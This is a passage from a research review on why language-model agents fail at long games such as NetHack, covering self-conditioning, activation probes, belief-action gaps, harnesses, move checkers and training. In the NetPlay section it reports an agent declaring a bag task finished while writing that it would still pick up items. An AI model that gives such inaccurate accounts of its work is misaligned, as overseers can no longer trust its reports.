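Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, instead removed the need for judgement. Their prompt contains a dictionary of 100 common five-letter words, each with a number from −99 to 99. On every turn the model receives one or more of these words and has to add their numbers to a running total. If the first words are "alarm" (88) and "coach" (−31), the correct total is 57. If the next are "doubt" (−64) and "cable" (−32), it becomes −39. The model has every number it needs and is told which ones to add, so it can only go wrong in carrying out the steps.

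The researchers scored each turn by whether the model changed its previous total by the right amount, so an early mistake didn't make every later answer count as wrong. They also recorded how long each model went without any mistake.

With one word per turn and no reasoning allowed, all but the two smallest of the seven models in the main comparison were almost perfect on the first turn. Yet even the best of them, Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. A model that got 99% of turns right throughout would take about 69 turns to reach a 50% chance of having made a mistake. Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the task went on, so a constant rate of rare mistakes can't fully explain the result. Larger models went many more turns without a mistake than smaller ones, although the task required the same knowledge of both.

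Sinha and colleagues tested whether accuracy falls just because the conversation gets longer. They rewrote the model's earlier answers so that a chosen share of them was wrong, then measured its accuracy on turn 100. Even with a perfect history, the models in the main comparison did worse on turn 100 than on turn 1, so length alone lowers accuracy somewhat. But the models also did worse as the share of wrong answers rose, an effect the researchers call self-conditioning. A likely reason is that training teaches a model to continue a text in the way it has been going, and a text full of wrong answers tends to continue with more of them.

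Models with over 200 billion parameters, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, were nearly perfect on turn 100 when the history was clean, but they still did worse when the history contained mistakes.

Reasoning made a much bigger difference. Versions of Qwen3 trained to reason before answering were just as accurate on turn 100 when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have made these models less likely to continue the pattern, or that the software may help by deleting their old reasoning from the conversation. The models' reasoning didn't refer to their previous answers. Presumably they added up the words again from the start, which they could do because the conversation still contained all of them.

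Asking an ordinary model to think step by step didn't remove the effect. Asking it to check its previous total didn't either, and the checks used up the context window and introduced new arithmetic errors. Showing the model only the most recent turns helped, because it needs only the last total to continue. A NetHack agent can't drop earlier turns as freely, because they might include the one on which a monster died.

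Sinha and colleagues also tested how many words a model could add up in a single answer with at least 80% accuracy. None of the models they tried managed more than six without reasoning. With reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 120, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 432 and GPT-5 reached 2,176. These models are from 2025, and newer ones may well do better.

The paper uses "execution" for all these failures, but the term covers more than execution control. When the researchers split the task up, the models were nearly perfect at looking up numbers and at adding two numbers. They slowly became less accurate when they had to keep a running total of numbers given to them directly, and did worst when they also had to look up the numbers. Most of the trouble therefore came from updating the total, which is state tracking. The experiment rules out ignorance and bad planning as causes, but it doesn't show that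 a model with an accurate record would fail to act on it.

### From small tasks to NetHack

Failing a small task predicts performance in NetHack better than passing one does. A model that can't follow one rule it has just written down, with the full history available, is unlikely to be more reliable in NetHack, which has hundreds of rules. But a model that passes the button test has only shown that it can apply a rule after being told which one to use. A NetHack player has to notice unprompted which rule applies, and none of these tests measures that.

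The stakes also differ. A greedy button press still earns a reward, often a good one, whereas leaving the dungeon by the first staircase ends the game. A model might break a rule more readily when little is at stake. The button test can't rule this out, so its 76% is not an estimate of how often an agent would ignore a fatal danger. The figure also comes from a single 2024 model.

Self-conditioning is the finding most likely to matter in long games, because an agent's log fills up with its own mistakes. Consistent with this, *TextQuests* agents repeated old actions more as their histories grew. Sinha and colleagues also reviewed published notes on failed runs in ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks, and judged that 48% of the failures resembled self-conditioning. That figure is only suggestive, since an agent may repeat a mistake because the original cause is still there. Games also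 give feedback on bad moves, such as reporting that the way is blocked, whereas the models in the adding task were not told that their totals were wrong. Researchers could test the effect in NetHack the same way, by editing the mistakes out of an agent's log and letting the agent continue from the same position.

The limit of six additions without reasoning may also help explain the failures in BALROG, whose agents had to answer with an action alone. Checking a corpse's age and species takes about four steps, close to the most these models could manage in a single answer, and the agent must also read a map and choose among dozens of commands. The staircase problem takes far fewer steps, so being unable to reason before answering is a less convincing explanation there.

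## Measurements of beliefs inside the model

The controlled tests judged a model's knowledge by what it wrote down, such as a list of button values or a diagnosis of a blocked port. A model may also hold information that it never writes down, and researchers look for this in its activations, the lists of numbers that the network computes for each token to produce its next output. No one decides in advance what these numbers represent. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how models work internally, notes that developers specify how a model learns but not what it learns.

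### How a probe works

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read one fact about the game from the activations. Suppose the fact is whether the hero carries a key. The researchers run the model through many game positions, save its activations just before it chooses an action, and label each set with the true answer. They then fit a formula that predicts the label, and test it on positions they left out of the fitting. The language model itself doesn't change. The simplest formula is linear:

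$$\hat z = Wh + b$$

where $h$ is the list of activations, $W$ and $b$ are the fitted weights, and $\hat z$ gives a score for each possible answer.

In *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, Li, Nye and Andreas (2021) probed two early language models, BART and T5, for facts about the state of a TextWorld game, after training them further on records of the game. The probe marked each fact as true, false or not yet known. With T5, it got every fact right for 96.9% of the objects and pairs of objects, but it recovered the complete state of the game only 53.8% of the time, compared with 9.7% for assuming that nothing had changed since the start. T5's record of the game was therefore useful but often wrong in some detail.

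### Why readable information may go unused

A successful probe shows that the model's internal representations contain the information, but not that the model uses it, because networks pass along much of their input whether or not the task requires it. In experiments with artificial data, *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) found that probes could recover a property well above chance even when that property was random noise that could not help with the model's task.

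A powerful probe may also compute the answer itself. If the activations contain an opponent's past moves, a complex probe could count them and produce a forecast that the language model never made. *Probing Classifiers* (2021), a review of the method, discusses this risk. The risk is one reason many researchers keep their probes linear.

Comparisons between probes and answers can also mislead when they use different metrics. In a medical test, *Interpretability without actionability* (2026) reports that a probe had a 98.2% chance of ranking a hazardous case above a harmless one, while the model's written answers caught 45.1% of hazards. The difference between these figures therefore doesn't measure unused knowledge.

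### Three games with hidden facts

An agent can play badly because it forms a wrong belief from what it has seen, or because it chooses a bad action given its belief. Sobotka and colleagues used probes to tell these two failures apart in three kinds of game, each with a fact that the agent has to infer.

In the matrix games, two players repeatedly choose A or B at the same time. The prompt lists the payoffs and all earlier rounds. The opponent plays A with a fixed probability that the agent doesn't know. In a small version of poker, three players each hold one card from a 20-card deck and bet for up to three rounds. The hidden facts are the other players' cards. In The Chameleon, four players see a list of 16 words. Three of them know which one is the secret word, and the fourth, the chameleon, has to bluff. Each player gives a one-word clue, and then they vote on who the chameleon is.

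The researchers used three open-weight models: Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, Alibaba's Qwen3 32B and OpenAI's gpt-oss 20B. The models had to reply with only an action, without any reasoning. The researchers trained linear probes on the activations at the last token of the prompt, just before the model acts. To get the model's stated belief, they gave it the same history and asked about the hidden fact directly. They could then score the probe's prediction and the stated belief against the truth.

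### From observation to belief

The probes did worse than the models' own answers in only one of the five comparisons, on the secret word in The Chameleon, where the researchers couldn't train an ordinary probe and used a rougher method. The comparisons somewhat favour the probes, because each ordinary probe was trained on many games labelled with the answers, while the model had to answer without such training.

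Sobotka and colleagues checked whether the probes were doing the inference themselves by training the same kind of linear formula on the raw record of the game instead of the activations. This formula did no better than chance at finding the game's equilibrium or the opponent's type, so Llama, the model they checked, must have done some of the computation needed for those answers. But the formula estimated the opponent's strategy almost as well as the probe did. That estimate is little more than the share of rounds in which the opponent has played A, so it may not count as a belief of the model.

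Beliefs became less accurate when the agent had to combine several inferences. In one version of the matrix games, the opponent was one of two types, and the prompt gave each type's probability of playing A. Probes on the larger models identified the type in more than 75% of games. When each type had separate probabilities for red and blue rounds, accuracy fell below 65%, compared with 50% for guessing.

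Beliefs also drifted as the games went on. Suppose one type plays A 28% of the time and the other 63%. Each time the opponent plays A, the odds that it is the second type should go up by a factor of 63/28, or 2.25. Each time it plays B, they should shrink to 37/72, or about half. On a logarithmic scale, the correct change after action $a_t$ is

$$\Lambda_t = \log\frac{\pi_2(a_t)}{\pi_1(a_t)}$$

where $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$ are the probabilities for the two types. The researchers measured how closely the decoded beliefs followed these correct changes. The correlation dropped below half its initial value by round 10 in the matrix games, and by the third turn in poker and The Chameleon. Llama's early updates in the matrix games were about the right size, but its later ones were too small. The beliefs that the models stated also became less coherent.

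As in TextQuests, state tracking failed even though the agent could see its whole history. Ten rounds is also a tiny fraction of a NetHack game. A probe on Llama's activations learned to recover the opponent's first and latest moves quickly, and those in the middle most slowly. A monster's death 80 turns ago would usually fall in the middle of a long NetHack log.

### From belief to action

For each matrix game, the researchers computed the best reply to the decoded belief, which is the action with the highest expected payoff:

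$$a^* = \arg\max_a \sum_{a'} \hat b(a')\,u(a,a')$$

Here $\hat b(a')$ is the decoded probability that the opponent plays $a'$, and $u(a,a')$ is the agent's payoff. Suppose playing A earns the agent 8 points if the opponent plays A and 2 if the opponent plays B, while playing B always earns 5. If the decoded probability that the opponent plays A is 70%, A has an expected payoff of 6.2 points and is the best reply. At 40%, A's expected payoff is 4.4, so the agent should play B.

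The best reply to the decoded belief would have earned more than the model's own play in about 95% of games. The researchers compared the best reply with the model's probabilities for both actions, so a model that gave the right action a 90% chance would still fall short. The 95% figure is therefore not the share of games in which the model chose wrongly. The researchers report that the conclusion also holds for the model's single most likely action.

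Llama's payoffs covered only 34.4% of the distance between random play and perfect play. If every game had the same stakes, an agent would get this result by picking the better action about two-thirds of the time. Playing the best reply to its decoded beliefs would have recovered 96.2% of the shortfall. Nearly all the loss in these games therefore arose between belief and action, and very little came from inaccurate beliefs. The pattern was the same for the beliefs the models stated when asked.

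Many of these games didn't require a belief about the opponent. In the paper's example prompt, action B earns 9.6 or 7.9 points and action A earns 4.2 or 4.4, so B is better whatever the opponent does. The payoffs were drawn independently at random, so one action is better in this way in half of all games. A model that chooses the worse action in such a game has failed to use the payoffs in its prompt, which is a simpler and more damaging failure than not using a belief.

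One cause of the gap is a bias toward the action called A. Llama often gave the best reply a probability above 0.9 when it was called A, but a much lower and more variable probability when it was called B. Llama still preferred A when the researchers listed B first in the prompt, so the bias was toward the letter rather than the first option. Writing the decoded belief into the prompt reduced the bias but didn't consistently increase the models' earnings.

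A preference for a letter doesn't depend on the state of the game or what will happen next, so it fits missing execution control better than either of the other explanations. But it can't account for the whole loss. The models had to answer without reasoning first, and fully comparing two expected payoffs takes four multiplications and two additions. That is close to the limit Sinha and colleagues found for a single answer, so too little computation may explain some of the failures in games where the belief mattered.

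Newer models did better. For GPT-5.4 mini, which also answered without reasoning, the best reply to its own stated belief improved on its play in only 8.5% of games with two actions, but in 28.1% of games with three. If one extra action has this effect, the two-action result is weak evidence that the gap would be small in NetHack, where an agent chooses among dozens of commands. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which reasoned in writing first, had more accurate stated beliefs in most tests, drifted more slowly and showed little letter bias. Among these models, the payoff comparison covers only GPT-5.4 mini, so it is unclear how much of the gap reasoning closed.

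### Reasoning, stated decision and action

When an agent reasons in writing, a researcher can look for a gap between its reasoning and its action without examining the model's internals. *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* divides each poker decision into the reasoning, the decision the agent announces, and the action it sends to the game. The agents had to write the announced decision on a labelled line, and the software compared that line with the action.

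The two almost always matched. They differed in 0.7% of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5, 1.4% for DeepSeek-Reasoner and 1.8% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. When the software instead guessed the decision from phrases in the reasoning, such as "should raise", the apparent mismatch was 26.4% for Haiku and 22.0% for Gemini. Most of that mismatch arose because an agent that considers calling and then prefers to raise mentions both, and the software often picked the wrong one. Any study that infers an agent's intentions from its free text could overstate the knowing-doing gap in the same way.

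The agents therefore did what they said they would do, and the gap was between their reasoning and the decision they announced. This result is narrow because the agent wrote the decision and the action a line or two apart in the same answer, whereas a NetHack agent may have to carry out a decision hundreds of turns after making it.

In 99.5% of the 218 cases where Haiku misapplied the rule it had just written, the rule called for a raise and Haiku did something more cautious. Its estimated chance of winning averaged 0.19 above the threshold for raising, so these were not near misses. The paper argues that an agent that simply couldn't compare numbers would err in both directions. This argument is weaker if the rule rarely called for a fold, because an agent that departs from a raise can only become more cautious.

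A further experiment used a prompt instructing Haiku to apply the rule mechanically, without commenting on the quality of the hand. Misapplied rules fell by about half, from 13.9% of decisions to 6.8%, and agreement with the reference action rose from 60.6% to 68.8%. Haiku could evidently do the comparison. Similar instructions had barely changed how Gemma pressed buttons.

Haiku's caution may have been partly reasonable. The experimenters wrote the rule, and Haiku copied it out because the prompt required it. Raising whenever the odds are slightly favourable is a crude way to play poker, and a model trained on a lot of writing about the game may have learned a better strategy. Some of the errors could then be cases where two pieces of knowledge conflicted and the agent acted on the one it hadn't written down.

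DeepSeek-Reasoner, which was trained to reason before answering, misapplied the rule in only 8.4% of its classified errors, compared with a third of Haiku's. It misjudged its chance of winning in 51.5% of its classified errors. The prompt lists the cards, so these misjudgments are more a problem of prediction than of state tracking. The two agents played about equally well but needed different fixes.

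### Right moves on a wrong map

Two studies of gpt-oss-20b in grid worlds attribute its mistakes to different causes, although both showed it the whole grid on every turn. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, decoded a map of the grid from the model's activations and worked out the best moves on that map. On average, 57.9% of the agent's wrong moves were right on the decoded map. In those cases the agent seemed to act sensibly on a false picture of the grid, which suggests that the errors came from state tracking.

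That share is probably too high. With only four directions to choose from, some wrong moves will match a wrong map by luck. The agent's moves also fitted the true grid (about 87%) better than the decoded map (82.5%), so the model must have had better information than the probe recovered. In the most maze-like grids, where the agent made the most mistakes, the decoded map accounted for only 37.4% of them.

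Okcu and colleagues added a key and a locked door. Before the agent reasoned, their probes correctly identified in every test position whether it had the key and whether the door was open. The prompt contained both facts, which makes this accuracy less impressive. Three moves in which the agent walked into a wall are more informative. When asked separately about the same position, the model correctly answered that the way was blocked.

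As the agent reasoned, its preferred move switched from a good one to a bad one 161 times. In 66 of these cases, the model correctly answered all six questions about its surroundings, the key and the door both before and after the switch. The questions didn't cover the route to the goal, so the agent may have known what was around it and still misjudged where a move would lead.

### Changing a belief to see whether the action changes

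The most direct way to find out whether a model uses a belief is to change the belief and see how the model acts. Sobotka and colleagues did this by adding the probe's weights to the activations, which pushes the model towards a belief such as expecting the opponent to play B. They compared the result with how the model acts when the opponent actually has that strategy. In the matrix games, this intervention moved the model's play in the right direction about 70% of the time, where chance is 50%. For gpt-oss in poker, the intervention did no better than chance.

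Okcu and colleagues had even less success when they tried to change the choice of move directly. Their edit produced the intended move in 3.6% of cases, the same rate as a random edit of the same size. Replacing all the activations for the last 12 tokens of reasoning with those from another decision produced the intended move in 20.8% of cases. Arghal and colleagues could change their agent's moves only by editing every layer of the network at once.

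Larger replacements thus tended to work better, which suggests that the information guiding the action is spread across the network and that a probe picks up only part of it. Early work on T5 by Li and colleagues fits this. They gave the model a story about beakers of liquid in which one was empty, and replaced its activations for a second beaker with those from a story in which the second beaker was empty. T5's next instruction then made sense with both beakers empty in 75.4% of cases, compared with 29% to 38% without the swap. A weak response to a small edit is therefore poor evidence that a model ignores what it knows. The payoff comparison in the matrix games avoids this problem because it involves no editing.

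Changing the written reasoning had a much larger effect. When Okcu and colleagues gave the agent part of its reasoning from a different position, it usually preferred the move that matched that reasoning over the one that suited the current grid. Even adding one sentence that recommended the second-best move usually changed its choice. An agent that reasons in writing can therefore have the correct position in its prompt and still follow a mistake in its written reasoning.

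No one has shown that any of this carries over to a long game. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) notes that research on the internal causes of sequential decisions has been limited to toy environments and static settings. Outside researchers also can't probe closed models such as GPT-5, because the companies don't release the activations. With an open model, they could start by using a probe to test whether the activations just before the agent eats a corpse contain the corpse's age. They could then swap in activations from a game with a fresher corpse to see whether the age affects the decision to eat.

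## Changing the memory, the interface or the training

Researchers need a model's activations to probe it, but they can change the software around it without them. They can keep the model fixed, change one part of that software, and see which failures go away. An external map or log should prevent state-tracking failures. Code that checks a condition before every move should make up for missing execution control. Training changes the model itself, so it could improve prediction, tracking or control.

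Few changes to an agent's memory, interface or training address only one possible cause of failure. With a tool that walks the hero to the stairs, the model no longer has to plan the route, remember it or press the right keys, so if the score improves, we can't tell which of these the model had been getting wrong.

### Ready-made skills in 2024

NetPlay, the harness in which GPT-4 Turbo picks from a list of ready-made skills, is an early example. Jeurissen and colleagues told the agent to win NetHack and let it play 20 games. On average it reached dungeon level 2.6 and survived 1,292 turns. The researchers stopped a game after ten answers in a row that didn't advance the game clock, which happened so often that most failures were not deaths. When the hero walks into a peaceful monster such as a shopkeeper, NetHack shows a prompt to confirm the attack. The agent sensibly declined, tried to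 walk the same way again, and got the same prompt. The next most common causes of failure were eating rotten corpses, fighting at low health and being overwhelmed.

The researchers then wrote a guide based on these failures and ran ten more games. In the guide, they told the agent to eat only freshly killed monsters, to stay on the first two levels until the hero was stronger, and to avoid getting stuck behind peaceful monsters. The guided agent survived 2,627 turns on average, about twice as long as before, often by eating fresh corpses and praying. The paper no longer lists rotten corpses as a cause of death, but it does list starvation, which happened because the agent often stayed on levels with too few monsters to eat.

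The guide may have taught the agent a rule it didn't know, but it also made the rule easier to follow. An agent that eats a monster's corpse immediately or not at all doesn't need to remember when the monster died. The improvement could therefore mean that the agent hadn't known the rule, or that it had known the rule but lost track of when monsters died.

Short test scenarios, with five runs each, show how much NetPlay depended on instructions. The researchers removed the name NetHack from the prompts.

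| Task | Successes without advice | Advice | Successes with advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put four objects into a magic bag | 1 | How to pick things up quickly and use the bag's menu | 3 |
| Hit a statue with a wand | 1 | Stand beside the statue and aim at it | 5 |
| Carry two very heavy objects past monsters | 1 | Kill the monsters first, carry one object at a time, teleport with the wand | 4 |
| Get past a boulder in a corridor | 1 | Remove the boulder, with directions for using the tools | 5 |

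Together these went from 4 successes in 20 to 17 in 20. In the boulder task, an agent that had only wands kept calling the exploration skill and ignored the boulder. Telling it to remove any boulder in its way, without explaining how, raised the successes from one to three. This hints that the agent lacked a cue, since the instruction contained nothing about the tools, but five runs are too few to be sure. In both failures of the guided bag task, the agent declared the job finished while writing that it would pick up the remaining items next, so its action clearly contradicted its stated plan.

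To find out how much of NetPlay's performance came from the model, Jeurissen and colleagues wrote a simple program that used NetPlay's skills but chose among them with seven rules in a fixed order, such as fighting nearby enemies, healing below 60% health and eating when hungry. Over 100 games it averaged 250 points on NetHack's own score, against 285 for unguided NetPlay. The paper labels the spreads in its results as standard errors, but they are too wide and must be standard deviations. On that reading, the 35-point difference has a standard error of about 52, so these games can't show that GPT-4 Turbo chose skills better than the seven rules. AutoAscend, an elaborate rule-based program whose exploration routine NetPlay borrowed, averaged over 11,000 points.

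### Letting the model write code

In January 2026 the blogger Kenny described a different kind of harness in *It's 2026. Can LLMs Play NetHack Yet?* The harness gave the model notes, reminders and one tool, which ran code the model wrote. That code could call functions for finding a path or exploring a level automatically. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 averaged a progression score of 2.56%, with a best game of 12.56%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 0.34% with the same tool, about the same as GPT-4o with BALROG's thin harness in 2024.

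Code allows an agent to decide on a rule once and have it applied on every turn. A combat loop, for example, could look like this:

```
while enemy_adjacent() and health() > 0.5 * max_health():
    attack(adjacent_enemy())
```

The loop checks the hero's health before every attack and stops the fight if it has dropped to half. A model that chose each attack separately would have to apply this rule every time, and might fail to do so when the log is long.

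But the loop accounts only for what the model thought of when writing it. Suppose the hero is fighting a jackal and a floating eye drifts alongside. Hitting a floating eye can paralyse the hero, often fatally, and a model that has read NetHack guides probably knows this. Once the jackal is dead, the loop attacks the eye because it is also an adjacent enemy. In the record, the agent would seem to have ignored a well-known danger, although the model never had a chance to consider it. A harness can therefore create an apparent knowing-doing gap as well as close one.

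The usual protection, used in NetPlay and later harnesses, is to interrupt the code when something changes. This only helps if the model then reconsiders its plan.

Kenny also found that the models rarely used their notes and navigated poorly. Tests of an agent that doesn't write notes can't show whether a better memory would help it, because deciding to write something down depends on execution control.

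In an informal observation, Opus 4.5 also read NetHack maps better in conversation than in play. This resembles the rotten-food example, except that the model failed to apply a skill rather than a rule. Distraction is a plausible cause, since a map is easier to read alone than among the other text of a game. The comparison is useful because poor navigation in play would otherwise suggest that the model couldn't read the map.

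### A log the agent doesn't have to write

Fox, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *PRO-LONG* that Kenny's harness hides old observations and keeps only a sliding window of the conversation. Anything outside the window is lost unless the agent has made a note of it. Their own harness, PRO-LONG, automatically records every observation and action in a file, so the agent doesn't have to decide what to note. The model can search the file with ordinary programming tools. The comparison agent had the same tools and could keep its own notes, but it had no log.

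For NetHack, the researchers had each agent play five games in a row from the same random seed and kept the log from one game to the next. They averaged the best progression score from each set of five games. GPT-5.6 averaged 24.5% with the log and 13.5% without it, over ten sets each. Moonshot's Kimi K3 averaged 11.3% with the log and 5.1% without it, over 15 sets each. The highest score in any single game was 40.8%.

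PRO-LONG did only modestly better in the first game, when the log covered only the current dungeon, and almost all of its advantage came later. The first game is the experiment's closest test of state tracking, and it gives the tracking explanation little support. In later games, the log also recorded how the previous heroes had died and, because the seed was the same, at least the layout of the opening level. A player who looks up where the stairs were last time is gaining new information about the dungeon, not keeping better track of the current game.

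Comparing the versions with and without the log also couldn't show whether the log would stop agents from making BALROG's best-known mistakes, because both versions' prompts already told the agent never to climb the stairs on the first level and to eat only fresh or known-safe corpses. Both versions could submit up to 30 actions at a time, and the software stopped the batch if the hero took damage or a new monster appeared. These safeguards may have prevented careless deaths in both versions.

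Fox and colleagues examined the log more closely on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3. These are the average scores for GPT-5.5:

| What the agent could use | Score |
|---|---|
| No log, all tools | 24.0% |
| Log, reading only | 23.1% |
| Log, reading and text search | 27.2% |
| Log, reading, text search and Python | 38.3% |
| Log, all tools, including writing files | 41.2% |

An agent that could only read the log did no better than one without it. This fits the TextQuests agents, which made errors that their complete history could have prevented. Scores improved greatly when the agent could analyse the log with a program, and it then depended much less on its notes. When the researchers deleted the agent's files after every turn, the version with the log scored 40.7%, nearly the same as before, while the version without it dropped to 19.9%.

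The log helped little in games where the current board showed most of what the agent needed, and a great deal in some games that depended on earlier events. This pattern is expected if the log works by improving state tracking. But in one maze game, where PRO-LONG scored 100% in all five runs and the comparison agent averaged 34.2%, the PRO-LONG agent wrote a simulator of the game and searched for routes of over 50 moves, besides looking things up. The log evidently helped it build a better world model, so a tool that only stores past events can improve more than state tracking.

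### Checking the move

A program can also let the model choose its moves but reject any that break the rules. Lou, Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues (2026) tried this in *AutoHarness* with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Illegal moves had accounted for 78% of the model's losses in a chess competition.

The researchers had the same model write a program to recognise legal moves. The game reported any mistakes and the model revised the program, about 14 times on average. In tests on 145 text-based games, the finished programs allowed no illegal moves. During play, the model proposed a move and the program checked it. If the move was illegal, the model received a warning and tried again.

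With this check, Gemini 2.5 Flash won 64.8% of its matches against the unaided version of itself across 16 two-player games. Against the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro, it won 56.3% of matches and lost 38.2%. On 16 one-player games, its average reward rose from 0.673 to 0.745.

The model wrote the program that enforced the rules, but this doesn't show that it knew them all along, because it had feedback while writing and some of the programs needed dozens of revisions. The model may also have proposed an illegal chess move because it had lost track of a piece, and the program corrects the move whatever the cause because it reads the position exactly.

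Even a simple check can matter a lot in a long game. If an agent makes a fatal choice with probability $p$, and a checker rejects it and lets the agent choose once more, the chance of two bad choices in a row is

$$p' = p^2$$

as long as the second choice is independent of the first. A lapse rate of 1% becomes 0.01%, and the chance of surviving 100 such occasions rises from 37% to 99%. Independence is optimistic, because an agent that misunderstands the position may propose the same bad move again. A checker that keeps rejecting that move would still keep the hero alive, though perhaps stuck.

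For old corpses, the check would take one line of code that refuses to let the agent eat any monster that died 40 or more turns ago. But the harness would have to record where and when every monster died, and the code would need an exception for zombies. A check on execution therefore works only if the tracking and the rule are already right.

### Skills without a better map

In *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder*, Cupiał, Tuyls and colleagues (2026) compared three versions of an agent that differed only in the actions they could choose. One chose single commands, such as a step east. Another chose from 78 human-written skills, such as exploring, fighting or picking up armour. The third could use both. In all three, the software tracked the map and inventory, and the agent received the same kind of observation.

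The researchers tested 14 models on NetHack without training them, mostly over 64 games per version. The table gives averages across the models.

| | Single commands | Both | Skills only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progression score | 0.69% | 1.88% | 1.98% |
| Deepest dungeon level | 1.19 | 2.79 | 2.88 |
| Cost per game | $4.35 | $1.36 | $0.59 |

Skills nearly tripled the progression score, mainly by getting agents off the first level. Agents reached the second level in 72% of games with skills, but in only 13% with single commands. Even GPT-5, which could reason before each action, reached it in 94% of games with skills and 34% with single commands. Most agents with single commands were evidently failing at exploration, long before they had to resist eating a dangerous corpse. Low NetHack scores are therefore weak evidence that models ignore the rules they know.

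Part of the difficulty is that one decision in NetHack can require several responses from the agent. To throw a javelin, it has to give the command, select the item and then choose a direction, sticking to its decision throughout. A skill carries out all three steps after a single choice.

However, the comparison doesn't hold memory completely constant. The prompt includes the last five turns and the two latest observations. One skill can cover dozens of steps, so five turns of skills usually reach much further back in the game than five single commands. Agents with skills may therefore have had more information about their recent actions, even with the same map.

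GPT-5 also played seven MiniHack tasks, where skills raised its success rate by an average of 55 percentage points. On a task that requires finding a wand of death and using it on a minotaur, success rose from 28% to 97%. GPT-5 never completed the hardest quest with single commands, but it completed it in 25% of runs with skills. For these tasks the researchers added skills for crossing lava, including one named "cross_lava_river". An agent that selects this skill doesn't have to work out how to apply its knowledge of wands and levitation.

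The researchers also removed one group of skills at a time from an agent running on Google's Gemma 4 31B. When the agent could use only skills, losing the exploration skills, which include using stairs, severely limited its progress. Agents that could also use single commands generally lost less, but the exploration skills were still their most important group.

One of GPT-5's games shows both the value and the difficulty of having a choice between skills and single commands. A guard in a vault demanded that the hero drop all the gold, which no skill could do. GPT-5 opened and closed unrelated menus, called the exploration skill with no effect, and walked north and back again. It then used single commands to drop its 650 gold pieces, followed the guard's corridor out and resumed exploring. The guard had stated what was required, so the delay came from GPT-5's trouble choosing the right kind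 of action, a problem that the skills had introduced.

### Training the model

Reinforcement learning had already made Schmied and colleagues' models explore more in the button game. Cupiał and colleagues applied it to NetHack with two small models, rewarding increases in the game's own score. Both models answered without reasoning. Their progression scores were as follows:

| Actions on offer | Llama 3.1 8B, before and after | Qwen 3.5 4B, before and after |
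|---|---|---|
| Single commands | 0.12% → 1.54% | 0.29% → 1.94% |
| Both | 0.90% → 3.37% | 0.94% → 3.64% |
| Skills only | 1.59% → 3.45% | 1.49% → 4.36% |

After training, agents with single commands had about the same progression score as agents with skills had before training. Combining skills with training did better than either alone. Both versions learned from the same number of decisions, but a decision to use a skill covers more of the game, so the agents with skills also saw more of NetHack during training.

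Imitation worked about as well as reinforcement learning for Llama. Llama scored 3.49% after training on 1,024 games that Gemma 4 31B had played with skills. Adding reinforcement learning after imitation raised Llama's score to 4.46% and Qwen's to 5.25%.

These gains don't show that the models became better at acting on what they knew, because the researchers did not test the models' knowledge of NetHack before and after training. Some of the improvement came from Llama giving far fewer invalid answers. Llama also relied more on a few useful routines, especially exploring, taking the stairs down, fighting and opening doors. On the MiniHack tasks, which it had not trained on, its average success with skills rose only from 56.5% to 61.8%, and it got worse at the task with the wand of death. An agent that had generally learned to apply its knowledge should have improved on that task too.

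*Learning When to Plan* (2025), a study of Crafter agents, comes closer to separating planning from execution. It trained agents first on examples and then with reinforcement learning. Agents whose examples included written plans did significantly better than those whose examples contained only actions. None of the agents collected a diamond, Crafter's final achievement, when playing alone, but a trained agent did collect diamonds when a person supplied the plans.

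The agent could therefore carry out the necessary steps but lacked a good enough plan. The web agents had the opposite problem and still failed most of their tasks with human-written plans. The difference may be due to training, which had taught the Crafter agent to follow plans, or to the person, who could watch the game and adjust the plan. In the second case, the person was also doing some of the state tracking.

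### Repair or replacement

A harness that improves an agent's results may have helped the model use its knowledge, or it may have taken over the part of the task that the model was bad at. One way to tell is to put a simple program in the model's place and leave the harness as it is:

$$M = P(\text{model}, H) - P(\text{simple program}, H)$$

Here $P$ is the average result with harness $H$, and $M$ is what the model adds. For NetPlay, $M$ was about 35 points on a score of 285, too small to distinguish from chance. Most of the score came from NetPlay's skills.

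Cupiał and colleagues don't report a similar test, but they ran a range of models with the same 78 skills, which partly substitutes for one. The small Gemma 3 4B scored 0.23% and GPT-5 scored 4.64%. The choice of model would hardly matter if the skills alone determined the score, so the better models must have contributed something, probably by choosing more suitable skills at the right moments.

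Lou and colleagues replaced the language model entirely during play, using programs written by Gemini 2.5 Flash to choose every move in 16 one-player games. The knowing-doing gap disappears here because the model no longer acts during the game. The programs earned an average reward of 0.870, compared with 0.844 for GPT-5.2 reasoning at length about its moves.

Dismissing such a program as outside help would be too strict, though, because the model wrote it. A person who makes a checklist and follows it has found a way to act on what they know. But when people write the skills, as in NetPlay and the work of Cupiał and colleagues, some of the knowledge comes from the programmers. GPT-6 Astra wrote its own harness before it won in September, although Kenny had been convinced in January that a winning agent would need a meticulously handcrafted one.

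A harness that checks moves could also measure the gap directly if it logged the moves it rejected. For example, if it blocks every attempt to eat old meat, the hero stops dying of food poisoning even if the model keeps trying to eat it, but the log shows how often the model tries. If the model tries less often after it receives a reminder or the age of each corpse, that support has improved its own decisions. If it tries just as often, only the checker is preventing these deaths.

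## Complete games won in 2026

In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra won a complete game of NetHack using a harness it had written itself. Earlier agents had explained the game's dangers correctly and then died from them, but Astra avoided every fatal mistake for a whole game. The win doesn't show how often Astra could do it again, or what had held the earlier agents back. Other agents finished Minecraft, Portal and several card games in the same year, and the differences between these games help show how much each win proves.

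### The NetHack ascension

Astra won NetHack 3.6.7 on 21 September, on its third attempt. It played a dwarven Valkyrie named CodexDelver on Hardfought, a public server. Kenny, the blogger who set up the run, believes this was the first time a language-model agent won the game. The server also recorded the game, so Kenny's account isn't the only evidence of the win. The record's file name contains a timestamp from 9 September. If that is when the game started, Astra took about 12 days and averaged roughly 3,100 turns a day.

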